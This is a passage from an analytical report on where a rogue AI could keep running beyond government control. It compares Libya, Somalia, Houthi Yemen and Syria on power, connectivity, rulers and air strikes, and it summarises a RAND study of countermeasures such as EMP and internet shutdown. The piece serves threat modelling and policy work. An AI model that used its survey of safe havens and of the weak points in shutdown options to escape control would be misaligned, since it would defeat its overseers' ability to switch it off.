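The AI on a single server steals $10,000 a month, which leaves at most $5,000 to pay him after fuel. If he puts *L* at $2 million, an invented figure, an added 1-in-400 chance of that loss each month is enough to make hosting a bad deal. If the AI pays him $1 million a month, the added chance has to reach one in two.

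The word "extra" matters because an al-Shabaab commander already lives under American airstrikes, and giving up an AI would not stop them. For him, *h* might be close to zero. Threats would work better on a militia leader who was otherwise at peace with foreign governments and had property or relatives abroad.

A host may refuse to hand over a guest even when it has a great deal to lose. In autumn 2001 the United States told the Taliban to hand over bin Laden or share his fate. They refused and lost power within three months.

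### An AI spread around the world

Governments would face a very different problem if the AI had already spread through thousands of computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for RAND, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly by itself. It assumes an AI that has spread or is about to spread worldwide, can survive without human maintainers and threatens a catastrophe soon.

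The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space to create electromagnetic pulses. Some players in the exercises run by Smith and colleagues also considered this. Vermeer calculates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Inside a windowless building with metal walls, the pulse would be a tenth as strong. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

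The commander's server might survive an electromagnetic pulse better than most. Long cables pick up much more of the pulse than short ones, so a machine in a concrete room with its own generator would be less exposed than one connected to a national grid.

Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. One way is to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could store the addresses it needed. Another way is to have the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Cutting undersea cables and disabling exchange points would slow traffic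 without stopping it, because there are more than 600 active or planned cables and over 1,000 exchange points. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it was already on.

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. He thinks such tools may be more promising than the other options, but they don't exist yet and could themselves escape control. They also could not reach an offline server in the compound.

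He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries in advance. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and the bombing of power stations or computing sites, which would be hard to do on a global scale. But he notes that measures that do less damage would probably be better where the targets are known and a global effect is unnecessary.

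The compound is a single building, so a government that found it could disconnect or bomb it. But if the same AI were also running in thousands of data centres, destroying the compound would achieve almost nothing until governments had removed the AI from those as well.

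## Libya, Somalia, Yemen and late-war Syria compared

So far the commander's town has not been set in a particular country, but his chances of keeping an AI running depend heavily on where it is. Most of the differences between the four countries are in who rules a town and for how long, what electricity it has, who controls its internet connection, how goods arrive, and how exposed it is to attack. For Syria, the comparison covers the period from 2015, when Russia joined the war, to December 2024, when President Bashar al-Assad fled.

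### Libya's two governments

Libya has had two rival administrations since 2014. Abdul Hamid Dbeibah leads the UN-recognised Government of National Unity from Tripoli in the west. Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army and a parliament called the House of Representatives hold the east, according to The Rio Times' *Libya Army Deputy Backs a Unity Framework* (2026).

The two sides are now discussing a merger. On 30 August 2026 a committee with four members from each side agreed that Libya should hold elections within 24 months under a single executive. The eastern parliament endorsed the deal in mid-September, according to The Rio Times's *Libya's PM Meets UN Envoy on Election Talks* (2026). That month Africa Confidential's *Under pressure, rivals agree an elite pact for unity* (2026) gave the deal at least half a chance of success. But the High Council of State, a second chamber based in Tripoli,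 rejected it on 5 October, according to Al Mayadeen English's *Libya Political Settlement Faces Hurdles Over UN-backed Dialogue* (2026). On 27 November Haftar's son and deputy, Saddam, announced that negotiators had produced a framework for unifying the state, but he published no text and named no partners.

A merger of Libya's rival governments would give foreign governments one authority to ask for help, but it might change little for the commander. Saddam Haftar has been negotiating with leading figures in Tripoli over how to divide the country's institutions, according to Africa Intelligence's *Saddam Haftar's bid to clear a path to the presidency* (2026). If each side kept its own soldiers, a minister in Tripoli would still need the Haftars' agreement to switch off a machine in Benghazi.

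Below the two governments, armed groups hold individual districts and can lose them very quickly. Abdel Ghani al-Kikli, known as Ghaniwa, controlled Abu Salim, a crowded district of Tripoli, for about a decade. He had an official title, and the state paid his men. On 12 May 2025 gunmen killed him at a meeting in a rival force's base, and by the next morning his enemies held his headquarters. An AI running in one of his buildings would have come under another group's control overnight. The Haftars have held Benghazi since 2017 and look more secure, though Khalifa Haftar is 83 and their hold may weaken when he dies.

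### Power, phones and ports in Libya

Libya has much more electricity per person than the other three countries. Its power stations run almost entirely on gas and oil, both of which it produces. The higher estimate of Bitcoin mining's power use is 98 MW, or 2% of the country's electricity, which implies average national consumption of about 4,900 MW. A thousand AI servers and their cooling would add only 0.3% to that.

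Armed men can interrupt this supply or take more than their share of it. When power is short, the state electricity company cuts off districts in turn, and it has complained for years that armed groups force its staff to spare the areas those groups control. In January 2017 most of western and southern Libya lost power. The company blamed an armed group near Zawiya, which it said had shut off the gas to several power stations. A commander with men near a substation might therefore get a better supply than his neighbours, but he could still lose it if another group shut off the gas.

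Oil income pays for fuel subsidies and many fighters' salaries, so the struggle over it also affects the grid. In late September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Dbeibeh reopens hostilities in oil war with Saddam Haftar* (2026) reported that the status quo between east and west was breaking down as Dbeibah sought control of the oil sector.

State-owned companies carry most of Libya's internet traffic. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's government cut off internet access across the country to hamper an uprising. Within weeks, engineers in rebel-held Benghazi had separated the eastern half of a state mobile network from Tripoli and reconnected it by satellite, with equipment and help from Gulf states. Holding the territory gave the rebels control of the connection, but they needed foreign backers to use it. In September 2023 phone and internet links to the flooded city of Derna, in Haftar's territory,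 failed the day after residents protested against the authorities. The state telecom company blamed a broken fibre-optic cable, but many residents suspected a deliberate cut.

Goods reach Libya through several working ports, some under Tripoli's authority and some under Haftar's. The UN has had an arms embargo on the country since 2011, and its panel of experts called the embargo "totally ineffective" in 2021. Foreign governments delivered armoured vehicles and air-defence systems to both sides despite the embargo, so it would be unlikely to stop a shipment of computers, which are legal to import anyway unless the exporting country forbids it.

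Libya is also currently the least exposed of the four to foreign air strikes. American aircraft carried out 495 strikes on Islamic State in Sirte in 2016, at the Tripoli government's request. In 2019 and 2020, Emirati drones bombed for Haftar and Turkish drones for the Tripoli government. A ceasefire has mostly held since October 2020, although in May 2023 Dbeibah's government used its own drones against what it called smugglers around Zawiya. Turkish troops remain in the west and Russian troops in the east, so anyone bombing a building in either area would have to be sure none of them were inside.

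### Somalia's private networks

Somalia has no national grid. About half of its people had electricity in 2022, according to the World Bank, mostly from private companies that generate it town by town with diesel and, increasingly, solar panels. Mogadishu's largest supplier has charged around 40 cents per kWh in recent years, a hundred times the Libyan tariff. At that price, powering and cooling one H100 server would cost about $49,000 a year, and thirty would cost about $1.5 million. This is less than running them on Libyan black-market diesel.

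Telephone companies are Somalia's best-known example of an industry that grew without a state. Looters had stripped the state telephone system by the early 1990s, and several businesses then built networks of their own, starting with satellite links. They had no licences to buy and almost no taxes to pay. They hired guards and made agreements with the clans on whose land they put up masts. Competition soon made international calls from Somalia among the cheapest in Africa.

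The lack of a state also caused problems that the companies were slow to solve. They often refused to connect calls to each other's networks, so many people carried several phones. They also depended on foreign carriers, which shut down al-Barakaat in 2001 by cutting off its international lines. But within months its founder helped to start another company, Hormuud, which became the largest operator in southern Somalia. The shutdown had left in place the staff, customers and business methods that a new company needed.

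By 2018 Somalis were sending about $2.7 billion a month by mobile phone, according to the World Bank. Parliament had passed the country's first telecommunications law only the year before. The regulator set up under that law now issues licences, including one to Starlink in 2025. In August 2023 the government ordered internet companies to block TikTok and Telegram, with patchy results.

In Mogadishu, a telephone company could house an AI better than a militia could. It has generators, cooled equipment rooms, guards, technicians and a fibre connection, and one more server in a rack would attract no attention. But it could lose its licence and its relationships with foreign carriers and banks by hosting the AI, so its managers would probably remove the machine once they knew what it was. An AI could more plausibly run there without the company's knowledge, but it would then be in much the same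 position as if it were hidden on a company's servers in Frankfurt.

### Taxation by al-Shabaab

The federal government holds Mogadishu with the help of African Union troops, but al-Shabaab collects taxes there too. UN investigators reported in 2020 that the group charged importers $100 for a 20-foot container and $160 for a 40-foot one arriving at Mogadishu's port, which the government controls and a Turkish company operates. It reportedly knew what the ships carried because it could obtain their cargo lists. In 2018, investigators estimated that a single checkpoint on the road to Baidoa earned the group about $10 million a year.

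An importer in Mogadishu therefore deals with two tax collectors, and a commander who wanted to keep his server secret would have to hide it from both. Al-Shabaab might charge him a monthly fee for the server, as he charges the AI.

Al-Shabaab has the longest record of rule in southern Somalia. It has held the town of Jilib and most of the surrounding region, Middle Juba, for well over a decade. But this territory is perhaps the worst place to run a computer, because Jilib has little electricity, al-Shabaab bans mobile internet, and the United States carries out air strikes.

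Al-Shabaab has outside help from Yemen's Houthi movement, across the Gulf of Aden. The UN experts on Yemen found in 2025 that cooperation between the two groups had reached unprecedented levels and included weapons smuggling, according to South24 Center's *UN Security Council Report Details Houthis’ Deepening Alliance with Terrorist Groups* (2025). This does not show that either group has supplied the other with computers.

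### Somaliland

Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence from Somalia in May 1991. It has its own army, currency and courts, and its presidents have handed over power peacefully after losing elections. In December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognise it. Almost every other government still regards it as part of Somalia, so it officially counts as territory the government in Mogadishu has lost.

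In practice, Somaliland's own police can enter most buildings and switch off equipment they find. Its capital, Hargeisa, has private electricity and telephone companies, and the Emirati firm DP World runs the main port, Berbera. Somaliland's authority is weakest in the east, where clan forces drove its army out of the town of Las Anod in 2023.

Somaliland would be a poor refuge for an uncontrolled AI because its leaders badly want foreign recognition, and helping foreign police is a way to earn it. In 2012 Somaliland took 17 convicted Somali pirates from the Seychelles and held them in a Hargeisa prison that the UN had helped to renovate. It might well hand over a wanted server faster than many recognised governments would. A commander sheltering the AI would be safer in a place where nobody can reach him, or where the ruler no longer seeks foreign approval.

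### The war in Yemen

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement from Yemen's far north, seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014. Saudi Arabia has led a coalition against them since 2015 in support of the recognised government, now based in the southern port of Aden. A truce largely held from 2022 until July 2026. The UN counts more than 1,600 deaths in the renewed fighting, and over 300,000 people have fled their homes, according to CNA's *Yemen's Houthis say Saudi attack kills 17*.

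The Houthis have been gaining territory in Yemen. They took the port of Mocha and the coast along the Bab al-Mandab strait in September, according to TASS's *Houthis say they control 10 districts in Yemen’s south, southwest* (2026). In mid-November government troops fell back to protect Aden, and Xinhua's *Houthis claim major territorial gains in Yemen, threaten Saudi oil facilities* (2026) reported that this left Houthi fighters about 70 kilometres from the city. The Houthis claimed ten more districts, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

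Houthi rule may also outlast the war. Gândul's *Orașul Aden, „linie roșie” în fața ofensivei Houthi* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which notes that the Yemeni government wants all its territory back, while Saudi Arabia is open to a settlement that would leave the Houthis with part of the country. On the first of the five questions, the Houthis therefore look stronger than any other ruler in the four countries today.

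They are also under the heaviest attack. Their spokesman put the number of Saudi air and missile strikes since the escalation at 5,183 on 16 November (Shafaq News, *Houthis seize coastal territory west of Aden*, 2026) and at 5,429 four days later (Shafaq News, *Houthis claim strikes on Saudi port, power station*, 2026), which would be about 60 a day. The Houthis have an obvious motive to exaggerate, and they may count every missile separately. But even at a tenth of that rate, three weeks of strikes on Yemen would equal the number the United States announced in Somalia between January and early December 2026. Naharnet's *Houthi media reports Saudi strikes on several cities in Yemen* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, describes the strikes more cautiously as near-daily.

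### Strikes on power stations, ports and telephone exchanges

Much of the bombing in Yemen hits the infrastructure an AI would need. Xinhua's *Houthi media says Saudi airstrikes kill 41 as Houthis claim strikes* (2026) cites Houthi reports of Saudi strikes in November on power stations in Mocha and in Saada, the Houthis' home province. Al-Monitor's *Saudi coalition launches 'special operation', Yemen's Houthis vow reprisals* (2026) reports that the coalition said it had hit Hodeidah, the main Houthi port, on 20 November and described its targets as weapons smuggling operations. The coalition struck the port again on the 25th. On the 29th it told civilians to leave the oil port of Ras Isa, and a Saudi news channel then reported at least three strikes on the berths, according to Xinhua's *Saudi-led coalition launches military operations against Houthis* (2026).

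The Institute for the Study of War thinks Saudi Arabia attacks power plants and ports partly to weaken the Houthi war effort and partly to force the Houthis into a settlement. An AI in Houthi territory could therefore lose electricity because of a border dispute unrelated to it.

Few Yemenis rely on the grid, however, because it largely collapsed in 2015 and people bought solar panels instead. A 2017 assessment for the World Bank found that solar systems had reached up to 75% of urban households and 50% of rural ones. Most of these systems run lights, phones and a television. Running one H100 server around the clock would take more than 200 times the panel capacity of a typical 300-watt household system, but Yemen has traders and electricians who know the equipment.

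The telephone network is also a target. On 23 November, strikes on telecommunications facilities in Hodeidah killed 17 workers and wounded 11, according to Houthi officials cited in Xinhua's *Death toll from airstrikes on Yemen's Hodeidah rises to 17* (2026), and several parts of the city lost phone and internet service. Saudi Arabia did not immediately comment. Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi coalition says struck Yemen port city, Houthis threaten retaliation* (2026) includes an AFP photograph of rescuers in the ruins of a state telecom building there. The outage was much more local than in January 2022, when a coalition strike on a telecom building in the same city took nearly all of Yemen offline for about four days.

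American and Israeli aircraft attacked Hodeidah and the neighbouring ports in 2024 and 2025, so ships went to Aden instead, where the recognised government could search them. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen's *Final report* (2025), officials found more illicit cargo as a result. In June 2025 government forces seized 750 tons of weapons and equipment. But the Houthis still had enough missiles and drones to continue their attacks, and The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) concluded from the panel's findings that sanctions had done relatively little to stop their purchases.

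The Security Council tightened those sanctions on 12 November 2026. It intends to decide by 11 January which commercial components states should keep from the Houthis, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production*. The list is for parts used in drones and missiles, so it may not include AI accelerators.

### Telecoms under Houthi control

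The UN panel found that the Houthis had full control of the telecommunications sector and spent some of the revenue on their military. This slightly overstates their control across the whole country, because the recognised government has run a small internet provider from Aden since 2018 and has allowed Starlink since 2024. But the main national companies have their headquarters in Sanaa. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research organisation, has called the finding concerning, partly because the Houthis also use the network for surveillance.

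An AI would be unlikely to use this network for long without the Houthis noticing. It would need either their permission or a satellite terminal, which they have banned. A foreign technician would also be at risk. The Houthis have detained UN and aid workers, and one employee of the UN human rights office, held since June 2024, recently died in their custody, Arab News reported.

Outside investigators would struggle to find a server running an uncontrolled AI in Houthi territory, or to learn anything about it. The UN panel could not enter that territory or make official contact with the Houthi authorities, so it investigated from outside. Of the 87 letters it sent to governments, companies and other organisations, 55 had gone unanswered by its deadline.

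### Damage to the Red Sea cables

Cables under the Red Sea carry a large share of the internet traffic between Europe and Asia. In February 2024 the Houthis hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* with a missile. The crew abandoned the ship, which drifted for days with its anchor down before it sank. Three cables broke in the same period, and American officials and cable companies thought the anchor had probably cut them. A Hong Kong operator estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe. Repairs took months, partly because repair ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters and insurance to enter a war zone.

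In September 2025 several cables failed near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and connections slowed in India, Pakistan and the Gulf. Investigators again suspected a ship's anchor.

Most users had slower service but stayed connected, because companies rerouted the traffic. The slowdown would hardly affect an AI that mainly writes emails. Repairs are a bigger concern, since the Houthis now hold the Yemeni shore of the strait and could probably decide which repair ships work near it. The Houthis could cut off other countries' traffic more easily than those countries could use the cables to cut off one building in Sanaa.

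### Whether the Houthis are a militia or a state

Lawyers often start from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which lists four criteria for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the ability to deal with other states. The Houthis rule most of Yemen's people. They collect taxes, run ministries and courts, and have issued their own coins since 2024. They have negotiated with Saudi Arabia and agreed to a truce with the United States in May 2025. Their borders are shifting, but this is true of many states at war.

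The Houthis, however, claim to govern Yemen, not to have founded a new state, and almost every country except Iran recognises the government in Aden. The Security Council treats them as an armed group under sanctions. They are therefore a de facto authority, and a much stronger one than the commander.

The Houthis are in effect the state for anyone trying to switch off a machine in Sanaa, because they could do it within an hour and nobody else could do it without bombs. They can also protect an AI they host by retaliating, which the commander can't do. They fire missiles at Saudi cities, and the coalition blames them for two strikes in November on Riyadh's tallest building. According to *As US steers clear of Yemen fight* (Lister, 2026), the United States bombed them for seven weeks in 2025 before agreeing to the truce, and it was still keeping out of the renewed war in September 2026.

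Retaliation has not deterred Saudi Arabia, though. On 25 November the Houthis threatened to attack Jeddah's port if the coalition bombed Hodeidah's, and the coalition bombed it the same day. An AI in Sanaa might be better protected from a single foreign raid than one in the commander's town, but it would be running in the middle of a large war.

### Syria before Assad's fall

Assad's government was losing the Syrian civil war when Russian aircraft began fighting on its side in September 2015. With Russian and Iranian help, it recovered most of the big cities. Kurdish-led forces with American support held the north-east, Turkey and its allies held parts of the north, and the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) ruled most of Idlib province. After a ceasefire in March 2020, the front lines hardly moved for more than four years.

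HTS and its allies attacked on 27 November 2024 and entered Damascus on 8 December. A host under Assad's protection in mid-November would have lost it about three weeks later, despite having had good reason to expect at least another year.

Assad controlled the cities, but electricity was scarce. Supply improved for a while after his army retook gas fields in 2017, but Kurdish-led forces kept the largest oilfields, and he depended on Iranian tankers. By his last years, most government areas had power for two to four hours a day. The officials who replaced him said power stations were producing about 1,500 MW when the country needed about 6,500.

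To run one H100 server around the clock on three hours of grid power a day, the commander would need about 300 kWh of batteries and a connection that could deliver 112 kW while the power was on. A building with a good connection could support one server this way, but thirty would draw 3.4 MW whenever the power was on, and the neighbours would notice.

A state company controlled Syria's international internet connection. The government used this control to switch off the internet across its territory for several hours on school examination days, to stop pupils from cheating. Goods came mainly through the ports of Latakia and Tartus. American and European sanctions made it very difficult to buy advanced computers legally.

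### Captagon and its protectors

Assad's Syria also had a large illegal industry with armed protection. It made Captagon, pills that usually contain amphetamine and are named after a former brand of medicine. In 2024, the World Bank estimated the yearly market value of Syrian-made Captagon at $1.9–5.6 billion. It put the profits of people in or connected with Syria at up to $1.8 billion a year, almost twice the country's earnings from all legal exports in 2023. These estimates rest largely on police seizures, which helps explain the wide range.

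According to the American and British governments, the army's Fourth Division, under Assad's brother Maher, protected much of the trade. Both governments put sanctions on several of the people involved. In 2020 Italian police found 84 million tablets in a shipment from Latakia. The police first blamed Islamic State, but later investigations pointed to producers in government territory. After Assad fell, fighters showed journalists a factory in a former crisp plant in Douma, near Damascus, and pills stored at a military air base.

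Syria's captagon industry shows that protectors inside a state can shelter large workshops that need electricity for years. The producers paid well and the government needed the money, so both sides had reason to keep the bargain. But pill presses are cheap and each batch can be sold as soon as it is ready, while an AI's machines are expensive and have to keep running. When the protectors fled, their enemies took over the Douma factory with the equipment still inside, and they would have taken any server there too.

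Russian air cover did not protect everyone in Assad's territory either. Russia installed advanced air-defence missiles at its base near Latakia but did not use them against Israeli aircraft. An Israeli minister said in 2018 that Israel had struck Iranian targets in Syria more than 200 times in two years. In May 2023 an air strike killed Marai al-Ramthan, a leading Captagon trafficker, at his home in southern Syria, and most reports attributed it to Jordan. Russia was defending Assad's rule, but not every business his relatives tolerated. An AI in a Syrian warehouse could not have counted on Russian missiles unless Russia wanted the AI to survive.

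### Idlib under HTS

The best electricity supply in opposition territory was probably in Idlib and other areas near the Turkish border. From 2021 a private company bought power from Turkey and sold it in Idlib through prepaid meters, and many customers had power for far more hours a day than people in Damascus. HTS had defeated most of its rivals by then. It ran an administration with ministries, courts and customs posts, and most goods came in across the Turkish border.

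Turkish troops in the province discouraged Assad from launching a new ground offensive after 2020, but Russian and Syrian bombing continued. American commandos also raided a house in Idlib in October 2019 and another in February 2022, and each time the leader of Islamic State at the time blew himself up inside. Both men had managed to live there quietly, even though they were among the most wanted in the world and HTS was hunting Islamic State members.

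This is the most favorable precedent in the four countries for an AI with a small installation, because a strong local ruler kept the electricity running but did not know who was in every house. The American raids show how such an installation might be lost, though the United States needed months of work with informants to find each man.

### Strong rulers and working infrastructure

Idlib and Somaliland each had both a firm local ruler and better services than the areas around them, as one would expect. Eastern Libya under the Haftars may also fit this pattern, though it relies on the national grid and so has blackouts too.

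Stronger rulers do not always have better electricity and communications, for reasons that differ from place to place. Mogadishu has the best telephone and electricity companies in southern Somalia, although its government cannot stop al-Shabaab from taxing the port. Competing businesses built those networks, and every armed group had some reason to let them operate. Al-Shabaab has much firmer control of Jilib but fears the internet. Assad controlled most of Syria's cities for years without enough fuel to light them. The Houthis are stronger than any of these rulers, but their missile attacks have led foreign air forces to bomb their power stations.

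Foreign ties explain much of this. HTS bought electricity from Turkey, an Emirati operator runs Somaliland's port, and Somali telephone companies pay foreign carriers. These arrangements improved infrastructure but also gave foreigners services they could withdraw. A ruler who has quarrelled with his neighbours is harder to pressure this way, but he usually has less to offer an AI.

### One server, tens of servers or a cluster

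| | Libya, late 2026 | Somalia, late 2026 | Houthi Yemen, late 2026 | Syria, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules, and for how long | Two governments in merger talks; militias hold districts | Weak federal government; al-Shabaab in much of the south; Somaliland separate since 1991 | Houthis since 2014, gaining ground | Assad until December 2024; HTS in Idlib; Kurdish-led forces in the north-east |
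| Electricity | Large gas and oil grid with long cuts | Private local supply, about $0.40 per kWh in Mogadishu | Mostly solar and generators; bombed power stations | Two to four hours a day under Assad by the end; Turkish supply in Idlib |
| Internet connection | State companies | Private companies; al-Shabaab ban in its areas | Houthi-run companies | State company under Assad; separate links in the north |
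| How goods enter | Ports under rival authorities | Mogadishu, where al-Shabaab also taxes; Berbera | Bombed ports; UN sanctions | Ports under Assad; Turkish border for Idlib |
| Exposure to attack | Low since 2020 | Frequent American strikes on al-Shabaab and Islamic State | Near-daily strikes | Israeli, Russian, American and Turkish strikes, depending on area |
| Largest likely installation | Tens of servers; a cluster only with a government's help | Tens in Mogadishu or Hargeisa; one in al-Shabaab areas | One; perhaps tens with Houthi support | One under Assad; perhaps tens in Idlib or under army protection |

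The last row is a judgement based on power, supply and protection, since nobody is known to have tried this. In Libya, thirty servers would draw well under 1% of the lower estimate of the power used for Bitcoin mining, and the grid could also supply a cluster of 256 when it was working. But Dbeibah or the Haftars would soon know about an installation that large, so it could survive only if one of them protected it.

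In Somalia, physical limits matter less in the capital than in the countryside. Electricity for a 256-server cluster would cost about $13 million a year at Mogadishu prices, and a customer that large would stand out to the government, the power company and al-Shabaab's tax collectors. Thirty servers could pass for a telephone company's equipment. In al-Shabaab's territory, even one server would need its own power supply and satellite link, and the group would have to permit both.

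In Yemen, one server could run on solar panels in a walled yard. Thirty servers would need about a hectare of panels, which the coalition could see from the air and might mistake for part of a military site. The Houthis could spread the machines over several buildings and supply them with fuel, but in wartime they would be taking that fuel from their own army.

Syria under Assad had only a few hours of public electricity, but the Fourth Division could have supported more machines than that supply allowed by diverting fuel to them, as it presumably did for its own bases. HTS could have powered thirty servers with electricity from Turkey, though Turkey could have cut off the supply. A large cluster would have needed Russia or Iran to provide the chips, fuel and engineers, and either country could have run the same machines more safely at home.
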